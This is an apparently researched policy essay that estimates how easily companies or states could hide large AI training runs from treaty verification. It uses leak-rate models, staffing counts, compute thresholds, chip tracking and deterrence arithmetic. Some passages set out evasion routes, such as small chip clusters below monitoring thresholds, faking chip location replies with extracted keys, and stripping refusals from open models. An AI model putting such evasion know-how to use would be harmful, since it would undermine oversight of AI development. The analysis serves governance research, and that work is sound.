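A trained AI model would be much easier to steal than an atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained detailed bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and it tested its first bomb only in 1949. OSTI estimates that the spying saved it at least 12 to 18 months. A stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it. A single insider with unrestricted access could copy the weights, which may take up only a few terabytes. If that happened, a state that had trained a model in secret might lose its lead as well as its secret.

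AI agents could shrink the staff further, but Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than human staff, because doing so raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

The table compares a company using its own computers with a state building a new site. The detection lags are rough judgements. The company's public lag is based on Kokotajlo's guess about how long developers keep new abilities to themselves, and the state's lags are based on the programmes above.

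| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Means of silence | Confidentiality agreements, equity, dismissal | Classification, prison, vetting, appeals to patriotism |
| Suppliers | Needs few or none for this run | Can compel domestic firms, but foreign makers of chips, memory and transformers can refuse |
| Money | $410–475 million worth of computing within a larger budget | About $5 billion, possibly from secret budgets |
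| Insiders | About 200 staff, who can resign and have some legal protection if they report a violation | A similar technical team, plus at least 50 operators and 1,000–3,300 builders, who take greater risks if they talk |
| Outside adversaries | Journalists, regulators, evaluators, competitors, foreign spies | Mainly foreign intelligence services |
| Likely detection lag, public | 6–12 months for the model, longer for the compute behind it | Several years |
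| Likely detection lag, party with a right to know | Possibly longer than the run, unless staff report it | From before training starts to several years, depending on the rival's sources |

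## From the number of participants to the odds of exposure

In the company case, about 65 people would know the full scale of the reference run. The chance that any of them exposes it depends on their number, how long they have to keep quiet, and how likely each of them is to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly says that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are.

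### The basic model

Suppose that N people know about a project and that each exposes it at the same small yearly rate, r, regardless of what the others do. The chance that one person stays silent for t years is exp(−rt), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance that all N stay silent is that figure multiplied by itself N times, or exp(−rNt). So:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−rNt)

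N × t is the number of person-years of secrecy. Ten people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as 100 people who keep it for one year. The AI company Conjecture warns staff in its *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years.

For 500 people over 18 months, or 750 person-years, the model gives:

| Yearly rate per person (r) | r × N × t | Chance of exposure |
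|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.075 | 7% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.75 | 53% |

The same project is either almost certain to stay secret or more likely than not to be exposed, depending on the leak rate per participant, which nobody seems to have measured for AI projects.

### Grimes's three secrets

The lowest rate in the table comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined whether popular conspiracy theories could be true without anyone having talked. Grimes estimated r from three real secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

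Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. In the basic model, this gives:

r ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × t)

For PRISM, he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 times higher.

He then applied the lowest rate to the conspiracy theories. If NASA had faked the moon landings and all 411,000 people who worked for it at its peak had known, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A hoax known to 29,000 climate scientists would have taken about 27 years to reach the same chance of exposure. A group that wanted to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years could have at most about 2,500 members.

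Grimes's formula differs slightly from the basic model because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one a year. This hardly matters for a few hundred people, but it lengthens the predicted life of very large conspiracies. Under the basic model, a moon-landing hoax would be expected to last only 1.8 years.

### The correction and the critics

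Readers soon found a mathematical error in the parts of the paper about groups that shrink over time. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died. That is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes fixed the error in a published *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk over time. His main results stand, because they assume a group of constant size.

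The corrected method is the right one for a training run, because people join and leave at different times. It means counting the person-years they spend on the project. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, uses the same method.

The headcounts are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017) calls them guesswork in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. The figure of 30,000 people in the PRISM case is the NSA's entire staff, but he thinks only hundreds or even tens may have been involved. If 300 people knew, r would be 4 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times Grimes's figure.

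Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts because they make r smaller and so favour the conspirators. This is a sensible precaution when arguing that a huge hoax would fail, but it makes secrecy look far too easy when asking whether 65 people could hide a training run.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises the opposite objection, that r is too high because Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones never did. Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together, since researchers had openly published the Tuskegee study in medical journals. Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased, but expects the large headcounts to more than make up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

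### What company leaks and spies suggest

The table shows the same calculation for two cases from earlier sections, Biopreparat and Dragonfly, and adds a count of the known Soviet spies at Los Alamos. "A few hundred" Google employees knew about Dragonfly, and the table uses 300. For Los Alamos, the rate is four spies divided by roughly 5,000 person-years of wartime work.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Implied r |
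|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 50,000, all staff | 15 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PRISM | 30,000, all NSA staff | 6 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700, officers of the whole health service | 25 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500, all forensic staff | 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Los Alamos | 2,000, laboratory staff | 2.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dragonfly | 300, people who knew | 1.25 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The rate rises as the headcount gets closer to the number of people who knew the secret, which probably explains much of the difference between the cases. For a rough check, the median organisation in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) had about 38,000 employees, and the wrongdoing typically lasted three years. Those figures imply a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, close to Grimes's, but they have the same flaw of counting everyone on the payroll.

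The reference project's headcount of 65 includes only people who know the secret, so a rate near 10⁻³ is a better guide than one near 10⁻⁶. Dragonfly is the closest match, but a single case is weak evidence of the underlying rate, r, even if the headcount is exact. With a constant r, a secret could still come out early or late by chance, so Dragonfly is compatible with any rate from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻³ (a 90% interval). For an AI company, a range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², with 10⁻³ as a middle guess, therefore seems reasonable. The recent press leaks from OpenAI and Google can't narrow this range, because nobody outside those companies knows how many people knew each secret.

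The true rate for leaks to a rival government could be higher, because some spies are never discovered. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, argues that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity for this reason. A fifth or sixth spy at Los Alamos would raise the rate in the table by 25% or 50%. But a state that vets and watches its staff might have a lower rate than Google did.

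### Where the assumptions fail

People don't all have the same r. The model still works if r is the average for the people on the project, and an operator can lower that average by choosing them carefully. Suppose six of the 65 have a rate of 10⁻² and the other 59 have a rate of 10⁻⁴. Removing those six would eliminate about 90% of the risk, but it would be difficult to identify them.

Leaks are not independent either. Several employees may talk after the same safety incident, or after seeing a colleague fired. For a given average number of leaks, this clustering makes it more likely that there are none. If a project expects one leak on average, independent leaks give a 63% chance of exposure. If leaks always came in groups of five, the chance would be 18%. But a shocking event could also make everyone more likely to leak, and an average based on quieter times would not include that increase.

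A leak may also fail to expose the secret. The Manhattan Project's 1,500 recorded cases of leaks and loose talk amount to at least 4 × 10⁻³ per person per year, about a thousand times Grimes's rate, yet none of them made the bomb public knowledge. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic methods, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years. Hagen gives the example of Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed with him, but the government dismissed the claim and the press paid it little attention. Rates based on exposed secrets, like those in the table above, already exclude failed leaks, but a rate based on a survey of how often employees gossip would include them.

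A leak can come too late even if people believe it. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation. An engineer who worked out the purpose of a 90-day training run on day 30, and complained to her manager first, could easily reach a regulator only after the run had ended. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, and such a run is a good example.

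The model also assumes that only witting participants can expose a project. At most a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit in the wrongdoing. Hagen points out that the people who spoke out in Grimes's three cases worked for the institution but weren't conspirators. The 90 staff who could infer the scale of the reference run may therefore matter as much as the 65 who see it. Over six months at a rate of 10⁻³, counting both groups raises the chance of exposure from 3% to 7%.

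Builders know less than the people who are told a site's purpose, but there are many more of them. One Abilene building took about 2.5 million hours of work, or 1,200 person-years. If each builder were a tenth as likely to expose a site in a given year as someone who knew its purpose, that work would carry as much risk as 120 person-years of work by people who knew.

Records can expose a project without anyone deciding to talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest, for instance, that governments could use customs data to track the main components of large computing sites. If insiders had a 10% chance of exposing a project and records and physical traces had an independent 50% chance, the total would be:

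1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%

In that example, even perfectly loyal staff would leave the operator with a 50% chance of exposure.

### Refusals

A refusal can end even a project that nobody exposes. Suppose that a project needs twelve irreplaceable actors and that each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all twelve agree is:

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

With only three actors, each with a 5% chance of refusing, the project's chance of proceeding would be 86%. The 5% is illustrative, since there seems to be no data on how often suppliers refuse secret AI projects. The actors also may not decide independently. If all twelve followed the same government's instructions, they would agree or refuse together, and the chance of proceeding would be 95%.

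Replaceable suppliers aren't veto points, but each one the buyer approaches might report the order. Suppose that every approach carries a 2% chance of a report, and that the buyer keeps asking until someone agrees:

| Situation | Average number of approaches | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Half of suppliers refuse | 2 | 4% |
| Nine in ten refuse | 10 | 17% |
| Nobody refuses, but the buyer needs 64 small vendors | 64 | 73% |

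The last row uses the earlier estimate for an order of 100,000 H100s. A buyer placing an order that large could still complete it if almost any single seller refused, but would be very unlikely to avoid being reported. Even when export controls don't stop a purchase, they could therefore help expose the buyer by forcing it to approach more sellers.

### The three cases compared

The table combines the earlier counts for the reference project. The years are counted from the first step the operator has to hide until the model is finished or, in the company's upper figure, until the public might hear of it.

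| | Company | Diverted chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witting participants | 65 (40–125) | 75 (45–255) | 85 (50–175) |
| Unwitting participants | 100–500 | 70–3,700 | 1,100–3,700 |
| Organisations | 1–2 | 5–80 | 10–20 |
| Irreplaceable suppliers | 0 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Years | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1.6–2.8) |

All three cases start with the same technical team. The diverted-chips case adds the people who organise the smuggling. There are five of them if the chips come through one large channel, and about 130 if two people at each of 64 vendors know enough. These people count as witting because they could expose the purchase, even if nobody has told them about the training run. The state case adds an assumed 10 to 50 officials. The unwitting group includes staff who could infer the scale of the run, site operators, outsiders with a right to question the company, and builders if the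 project needs a new site.

In the diverted-chips case, the irreplaceable suppliers are large intermediaries. For a state that hasn't stored enough chips, the irreplaceable suppliers could be TSMC, ASML, or the memory makers acting together.

Technical staff are the least certain part of the witting count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, as estimating that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. This falls between the low and middle estimates of 55 and 200 staff. The share of staff who see the full scale is also uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 85 of GPT-4's 287 contributors (30%) as core, and 712 of the 1,254 for Google's Gemini (57%). The 65 out of 200 assumed here is near the lower end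 of that range, though core contributors don't necessarily know everything about a run.

The next table gives the chance that a witting participant exposes the project. Each cell shows the result for the middle estimates, then the range from the lowest headcount and shortest time to the highest headcount and longest time.

| Yearly rate per person | Company | Diverted chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|
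| 10⁻⁴ | 0.3% (0.1–1%) | 1.5% (0.4–7%) | 1.7% (0.8–5%) |
| 10⁻³ | 3% (1–12%) | 14% (4–53%) | 16% (8–39%) |
| 10⁻² | 28% (10–71%) | 78% (36–100%) | 82% (55–99%) |

The figures for the last two cases are probably too high for the same r, because they treat everyone as present from start to finish. If a state involved 20 officials for two years but brought in its 65 technical staff for only the last six months, the total would be about 73 person-years instead of 170, and the chance of exposure at 10⁻³ would fall from 16% to 7%. Including the builders, with 1,200 person-years at a rate of 10⁻⁴ each, would raise the total chance to about 18%.

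The comparison between columns also assumes that r is the same in each. It may well be lower for a state that can imprison people who talk, and higher for smugglers who can reduce their sentences by cooperating with prosecutors. A state with r = 10⁻⁴ would be less likely to be exposed by its witting staff than a company with r = 10⁻³, even though the state has more such staff and needs to keep the secret for longer.

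A state that needs foreign suppliers also risks being refused the hardware. If it has three irreplaceable suppliers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, its chance of getting the hardware is about 86%. If there is also a 16% chance of exposure by insiders, the chance of getting the hardware and keeping the secret is about 72% (0.86 × 0.84). Evading inspections could lower this further by adding accomplices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a state that needs people to tamper with chips or find flaws in their security.

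The leak rate matters most in all three cases. In the company case, the chance of exposure rises from 0.3% to 28% across the plausible range of r. At the middle rate, increasing the witting group from 40 to 125 people raises the chance only from 2% to 6%, and lengthening the project from three months to a year has about the same effect. Headcount would matter more if AI agents could replace most of the people who see the full scale. Even at the highest rate, ten witting people would have only about a 5% chance of exposing a six-month project.

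## What detection and verification regimes can rely on

A government that agrees to limit its AI training will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits the task of checking into four questions. Three concern data centres that inspectors can visit: whether the models a rival has declared came from the computing work it declared, whether those models follow the rules, and whether the declared work accounts for everything the site could have computed. The fourth is whether anyone has hidden a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

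At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and rerun parts of the declared work, even if every employee lies to them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building while inspectors check that the machines stay off. Inspectors can't use these methods at a hidden site, so they depend on physical traces and on people who know something about it. The number of participants therefore matters most for undeclared computers.

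Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. They call the compute threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Searching has such a point because smaller sites have fainter physical traces and fewer employees who could talk. Inspectors check known chips individually, so monitoring them has no obvious breaking point.

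If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Any hidden stock would then shrink as its chips failed. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. That is a serious gap when the government that should be enforcing the rules is running the secret project.

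### Whom each design turns into a witness

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals. Seven put inspectors inside data centres, but only five protect whistleblowers, four use interviews or informants, and two monitor where AI researchers work. The table shows four of these proposals, all of which aim to catch states as well as companies. The Oxford Martin report is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues.

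| Possible witness | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Scher and Thiergart | Oxford Martin report | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production tracking | Production tracking, inspections | Production tracking, inspections | Production tracking, caps on output |
| Sellers and shippers | Register of chip locations | Register, export controls, financial intelligence | Register | Register, export controls, searches for illegal trade |
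| Data-centre operators | Inspectors, cameras | Inspectors, cameras | Inspectors, cameras | Inspectors, cameras, chips moved to monitored sites |
| Researchers | Interviews or informants | Interviews or informants, employment monitoring | Interviews or informants | Interviews or informants, employment monitoring |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so an operator would have to defeat all six.

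The technical layers still need a lot of research, and operators could probably get around them today. The human layers could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The six layers are also less independent than they look when a site is hidden, because a device that intercepts data between chips can't detect anything until somebody attaches it. An inspector looking for an undeclared building would therefore depend mainly on the human layers and on tracking chips before they disappear.

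Scher and Thiergart put chip tracking first, partly because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But an operator who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

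In this design, the best evidence comes from chip factories and the companies that handle chips after them, none of which need to know about any training run. Comparing a factory's production records with an inspector's count at a data centre is enough to show that chips are missing, although not who has them. The Oxford Martin report relies on much of the same evidence, including factory inspections, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves out.

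MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes furthest and would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would look for existing chips using supply records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Police could be very effective against a company or a smuggler, but they could not be relied on to report their own government. To address this, the draft explicitly supports independent checks by the United States and China.

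All four designs give inspectors access to many people who would otherwise be hard to question. A seller who today feels no duty to report an odd order would have to record where the chips went, and a false record would itself be evidence.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

In the leak model, the state case had a 1.7% chance of exposure by witting participants if each had a yearly leak rate of 10⁻⁴, and a 16% chance at 10⁻³. A whistleblower programme is meant to raise the leak rate from the lower figure to the higher one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends private reports on a narrow set of subjects, so that an engineer could reveal a violation without publishing her employer's methods. It also considers how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. This is the hardest part, because even an international body that promises whistleblowers confidentiality can't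 stop a government from imprisoning them.

Interviews don't depend on anybody volunteering. Suppose that a country has 5,000 researchers who could work on frontier AI, 65 of whom know about a secret run. If inspectors interview 100 people at random, the chance that they speak to at least one of the 65 is about 73%:

1 − (1 − 65/5,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73%

The person may lie successfully, of course. The table shows the chance of exposure for different levels of skill in detecting lies.

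| Chance of catching each witting interviewee | 65 people know | 10 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 48% | 10% |
| 90% | 69% | 16% |

These figures are illustrative, and an operator could keep staff who know about the project off the list of researchers. That is one reason to monitor employment as well. If several dozen experienced engineers leave their jobs and can't say where they work now, inspectors can ask about them.

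Headcount matters much more here than for voluntary leaks. Better lie detection would increase the difference, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, hopes that AI will make better detection possible. Both the group and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warn that such technology could be abused. A government with a reliable lie detector could also use it to question people about their political opinions.

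AI agents could make interviews less useful by replacing the staff who would be interviewed. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. Such refusals could block a project with very few humans. But a government could get around them by training its own agents or removing the refusals from an openly available model, so this safeguard would probably work better against companies that rent their agents.

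### How the threshold changes the task

Four of the eight proposals set limits on training compute: MIRI's draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two columns of the table show how much hardware could exceed each limit in 90 days under the reference project's assumptions.

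| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | H100e needed | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 320,000 | 410 MW |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 320,000 | 410 MW |

The reference project, at 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a licence under the last two proposals but wouldn't exceed their limits on total compute. It would exceed MIRI's limit in about seven hours.

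A patient operator could break MIRI's limit with even less hardware than the table suggests. With 100 H100e at 40% of full speed:

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The chips would fit inside a 12-metre container, with no distinctive signature visible from outside. They would cost about $3 million at the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty (roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s), and a single reseller could supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the electricity use, around 100 kilowatts, matches that of many mid-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions. If inspectors had records for a million customers and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

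Few people could expose the run. A team that copies a known method might plausibly have ten people. At a leak rate of 10⁻³ per person per year, the chance that at least one of them would talk during those 290 days is 0.8%. At 10⁻², it is only 8%.

MIRI's cap of 16 H100e partly solves this problem. With a limit only on total compute, the operator of a container with 100 chips doesn't break the rule until day 290, and inspectors have to prove what the chips did. The operator would break a hardware cap by installing the seventeenth chip. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would pass MIRI's lower threshold for monitoring in 18 days. Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The reference project's hardware could run at ten times that speed, so it would be illegal even before a run began.

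Low thresholds also make declared computers harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart give the example of letting groups of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The outside connection would be fast enough to serve text to customers but too slow to exchange the gradients that a large distributed run needs. Yet 128 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about 226 days, so a measure designed to prevent a run the size of the reference project wouldn't prevent a violation of that limit.

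MIRI has good reasons for choosing a low number anyway. Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and developers get better models from the same compute every year. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in 2026, took about the same amount, according to the estimate in the staffing section.

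Still, a violation that inspectors can't detect may also be too small to matter much. An operator that needs 290 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can't experiment much or correct mistakes, and won't catch up with today's leading models. The main argument for MIRI's threshold is that better algorithms could make runs of this size matter more. The main argument against it is that governments might decide the whole agreement was worthless if violations routinely went undetected. A high limit on training combined with a low cap on unmonitored hardware might reduce that problem.

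*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so its six layers of verification don't cover a run near MIRI's limit. Anyone who combines the two proposals can't assume that methods designed for one will work for the other.

### How much a state could hide

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed attempt to estimate a state's hidden compute. It recommends that the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit, and then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the verification equipment at 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, which would be $5–50 million for a $5 billion site the size of the reference project.

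AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment under the group's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100e. The scenario describes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, compared with a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

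Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced. These figures are consistent if they refer to a world total of 200 million chips.

| Figure | H100e | Share of world compute | Equivalent reference projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 |
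| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 15 |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 28 |
| Chips left untraced | 3 million | 1.5% | 30 |

The 98.5% is probably 100% minus the high end of the interval, rounded. The scenario describes one possible project, so its 500,000 H100e doesn't have to match the median. Rodriguez and Cox's figure of about 99% is the share of AI compute that normally sits in large data centres that countries could declare. It doesn't measure how many chips a determined government could divert.

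The estimate is less reassuring than "98.5% traced" sounds, for two reasons. The interval assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. It also counts the chips China could divert without *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might strongly suspect a diversion and still be unable to prove it. On the other hand, according to a reply to the comment, the 1.5 million median doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

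Present experience suggests that 1.4%, the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range, could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's compute at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten's roughly one million chips without a known owner would be 5%. But both would be much smaller shares of a world total of 200 million H100e. The smuggled chips would be 0.33% of it, and they belong to many different buyers. The range therefore seems possible if governments track chips far better than they do now.

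### Would the hidden project be too slow?

The AI Futures Project argues that a hidden project would have too little compute to make dangerous progress quickly, not that inspectors would always find it. Its best guess is that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would be six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

In the scenario about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research. A project with 500,000 would therefore have 200 times less. If the slowdown compounds in the same way for each factor of ten (an assumption the group's tenfold figure doesn't establish), the result is:

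6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62 times slower

Using 3.5 and 8 instead gives a range of 18 to 120. With 1.5 million H100e, the central figure would be about 26. A process that would take six months with all the research compute would then take 13 to 31 years in secret. This broadly agrees with Astral Codex Ten's report that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage.

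The operator could progress slowly towards superintelligence and still finish individual training runs quickly. With 500,000 H100e, it could complete the reference run in 18 days. It would exceed the two 10²⁷ FLOP training limits in the table above within about two months, and all the others almost immediately. The AI Futures Project's argument is reassuring if the aim is to prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence first, but not if the aim is to prevent even one secret model that could help to make a biological weapon.

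The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. Most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. They also haven't settled how much a covert project could gain by stealing a model's weights or training on a stronger model's outputs. Either would let the project skip years of work that it lacked the compute to do.

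Algorithms are a larger problem, because they spread much more easily than chips. The plan makes research public so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery, but this also gives covert projects every discovery. The group proposes letting the permitted projects improve mainly by adding compute, which a covert project can't copy. A commenter objects that the covert project could rediscover forbidden algorithms. If it found one ten times more efficient, and the permitted projects weren't allowed to use it, the central slowdown would fall from 62 to about 10.

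Another commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion goes further, arguing that tracking chips would be almost useless if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew of it. Each government could then run many such systems in secret. A different commenter thinks this is unlikely because, they say, about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Nobody in the discussion gives evidence for that figure, but the disagreement matters because the efficiency of future algorithms affects a covert project's prospects at least as much as the share of chips it can hide.

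The plan also pauses the permitted projects in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Rodriguez and Cox say a covert project couldn't keep pace with the permitted ones. During the pause, however, even a slow covert project could catch up with them and then overtake them.

An agreement might also collapse before the hidden project succeeds. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If that happened, the declared data centres would probably be a greater danger than the hidden one. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls their extra computing power "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to the research that the deal had prevented. The AI Futures Project acknowledges his critique and says a version of the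 plan could address it by limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

### Detection in time to deter

A rule deters a government if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Let G be the gain from finishing a secret project, L the loss from being caught in time, and p the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G ÷ (G + L)

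If the loss equals the gain, p has to exceed 50%, but if the loss is nine times the gain, p only has to exceed 10%. At the 16% chance of exposure by insiders in the state case, the loss would need to be more than five times the gain. Physical traces and foreign spies would raise p, so a smaller loss might be enough.

These sums are much less encouraging if a government thinks a secret model would give it military superiority, because few penalties would be five times as large as that gain. MIRI mentions economic sanctions as a way to make reluctant countries join its agreement, but a government expecting to dominate its rivals within a few years might accept them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model penalties, and their analysis ends when a violation is discovered.

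Timing matters as much as the size of the penalty. A state building a new site for the reference project would finish about 19 months after clearing the land. If other governments needed three months to confirm a report, agree on a response and act, they would have to discover the site within 16 months, before training had begun. The table assumes the same three-month response and a constant yearly chance of discovery.

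| Project | Time needed | Caught in time at 10% a year | Caught in time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day run on existing computers | 3 months | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 100 H100e passing 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 months | 6% | 18% |
| State builds a site and trains | 19 months | 13% | 38% |
| Ten-year covert project | 10 years | 64% | 97% |

Inspectors have a good chance of success with ordinary investigative methods only in the last row. This is the best argument for restricting a covert project's compute, even if nobody can cut it off entirely, because a slower project gives people more opportunities to leak and inspectors more time to follow up. More time doesn't guarantee detection, since Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 15 years.

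For a 90-day run on declared computers, investigators have to notice the run and respond almost at once. Monitoring has to be continuous, and someone must have authority to stop the machines without first going through a long diplomatic argument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests caution about giving one party this power and would require several parties to approve enforcement. Each additional approval makes abuse harder but delays the response.

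An agreement can save time by making refusal to cooperate a violation. Nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign that a country may be hiding something. If inspectors asked to enter a building and the government turned them away, other countries could respond without first proving that the building contained AI chips. The government might still finish its training run in the meantime, so the response would have to begin quickly.

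### Could rivals stop a project without inspectors?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, claims that rival states would detect and disrupt AI projects they considered destabilising. If this is right, the threat of sabotage could deter a dangerous project even without a treaty or inspections.

The claim is plausible for very large projects at known developers, given how early Soviet spies found the Manhattan Project. But an intelligence service that knows about a data centre may not know what its owner is training there or whether the model will be dangerous, because dozens of ordinary runs could look much the same from outside.

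*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar objection to a threat in the AI Futures Project's plan, under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's computers. Radar can detect approaching missiles, which gives nuclear deterrence a fairly clear signal, but no instrument can show that an AI project has become intolerable. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so they might wait too long or attack a harmless project.

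They might also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If one country's economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's, it could gain by provoking the destruction of both sides' computers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before such an attack. In reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that a better procedure would help, but argues that open research and the ability to retaliate would still be safer than the present situation.

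The threat of sabotage looks weakest against secret projects. A rival can't disable a building it hasn't found, and the threat encourages governments to hide their projects or divide them among several sites. The rival would also have to find them without a treaty's chip records, interviews or protected whistleblowers.
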